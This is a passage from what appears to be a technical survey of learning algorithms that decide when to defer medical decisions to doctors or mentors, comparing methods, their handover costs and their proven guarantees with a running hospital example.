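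Stricter error levels don't stop the losses allowed at each update from adding up. To prevent that, the hospital has to require an actual gain from each update or compare every candidate policy with its original practice. The second option requires recent results for the original practice, so some patients would have to keep receiving it. The records should note whether the program or a doctor made each decision. Otherwise the next learning algorithm will treat the program's choices as the doctors' judgement.

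### Learners that choose when to ask for help

DPRL does not penalize deferring, while other methods penalize handing over to a person or limit how often it may happen. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, consider a hospital that receives a finished policy from elsewhere and must decide when to overrule it. In "knows what it knows" learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and colleagues described in 2011, a learner must either give an accurate answer or return "I don't know".

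Two further papers deal with irreversible mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that only has to avoid disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the learner must also earn a high reward.

| Method | Who takes over | Cost of a handover | Proven result |
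|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | The policy behind the local records | A constant c, subtracted from the value | No bound on performance |
| Straitouri and colleagues | A person whose behaviour may change | A set cost per step for human or machine control | Value estimates converge if the rule for who acts stays fixed |
| "Knows what it knows" | Any source that reveals the outcome | No price, but a limited number | With high probability, every answer is accurate and the number of deferrals is polynomial |
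| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding disaster | A mentor with a fixed policy | No price, but an ever lower rate | Total risk approaches the mentor's |
| Plaut and colleagues, earning reward | A mentor | No price, but an ever lower rate | Average reward approaches the mentor's |

Joshi and colleagues defer at a given step if

Pr[ value of following the policy now < value of deferring now − c ] > τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. The program estimates this probability by sampling many environments that fit the records. Both values take into account that it may defer again later.

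Unlike DPRL, which requires enough evidence to act, this rule requires enough evidence to defer. Suppose the imported policy prescribes treatment 2 in B and C. If the hospital starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, its records imply about a 3.5% chance that treatment 2 is the worse choice in B and about a 22% chance in C. With τ = 0.05 and no cost, the program would defer in C but act in B, on the evidence of ten patients. A positive cost makes it less likely to defer.

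Looking ahead helps when problems develop over several steps. In a small simulation, the imported policy made bad choices in three states that looked harmless but could lead to a harmful one. The method deferred in those three states, while a version that used only the next reward did not defer until the harm had occurred.

In a diabetes simulator, Joshi and colleagues' method deferred on 40% of decisions and scored 36.9, compared with 34.2 for the expert alone and 13.2 for the imported policy alone. Combining the two can outperform either one because the expert and the policy each make the decisions they are better at. But the "expert" was another learned program, and Joshi and colleagues assume that whoever takes over follows the logged policy exactly.

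Straitouri and colleagues drop that assumption. Their system first learns from records of people working alone, then continues to learn while people and the machine work together. The second stage can pick up changes in people's behaviour, but it took 100,000 to 200,000 simulated drives in which the system tried out different handovers, something a hospital could not do with patients. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) proves that the average shortfall from the best switching rule shrinks towards zero, but its learner also improves by trying things out.

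### Deferrals that teach the learner something

Sharma and colleagues contrast their offline method with "knows what it knows" learning, which needs a polynomial number of deferrals, meaning the number grows moderately as the problem gets larger or the required accuracy increases. To estimate all eight success rates in the hospital with at most a 5% chance that any estimate is off by more than 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 290 outcomes per treatment in each state, or 2,300 in all.

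That limit holds only if each "don't know" gives the learner an outcome it lacks. When the hospital defers in state B, 29 patients in 30 get treatment 1, which it already has plenty of data on, so collecting 290 outcomes for treatment 2 would take about 8,700 visits to that state.

In Plaut and colleagues' work, a mentor shows the learner which action to take. In the 2024 paper, the learner must maximise the product of its chances of avoiding disaster at each step, because the average of those chances can be high even when disaster is likely overall. For example, a learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is right 99% of the time, but if each mistake carries a 5% risk of disaster, its chance of avoiding disaster across all 100 is 0.6%.

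The learner decides when to ask by measuring how similar a situation is to earlier ones. This relies on the assumption that copying in situation x what the mentor did in situation x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. Even with this assumption, any learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a disaster in the worst case. The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the class of policies that apply a cut-off to a single measurement qualifies only if no adversary can choose the exact measurements.

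The 2025 paper compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows their own path. Under some earlier definitions, a learner that had ruined its situation could still count as successful if it acted as well as possible from then on.

The reward guarantee weakens quickly as the number of measurements n increases, because the bound on the total shortfall is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one measurement and about 17 billion times as many with 16 measurements.

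The comparison with the mentor also limits what such a learner can achieve. If the mentor would give treatment 1 in state B, a learner that copies this choice meets the standard even if treatment 2 is far better. Plaut and colleagues mention an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) that a learner can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Doctors occasionally use treatment 2 in state B, but the hospital is still trying to find out whether it is safe there.
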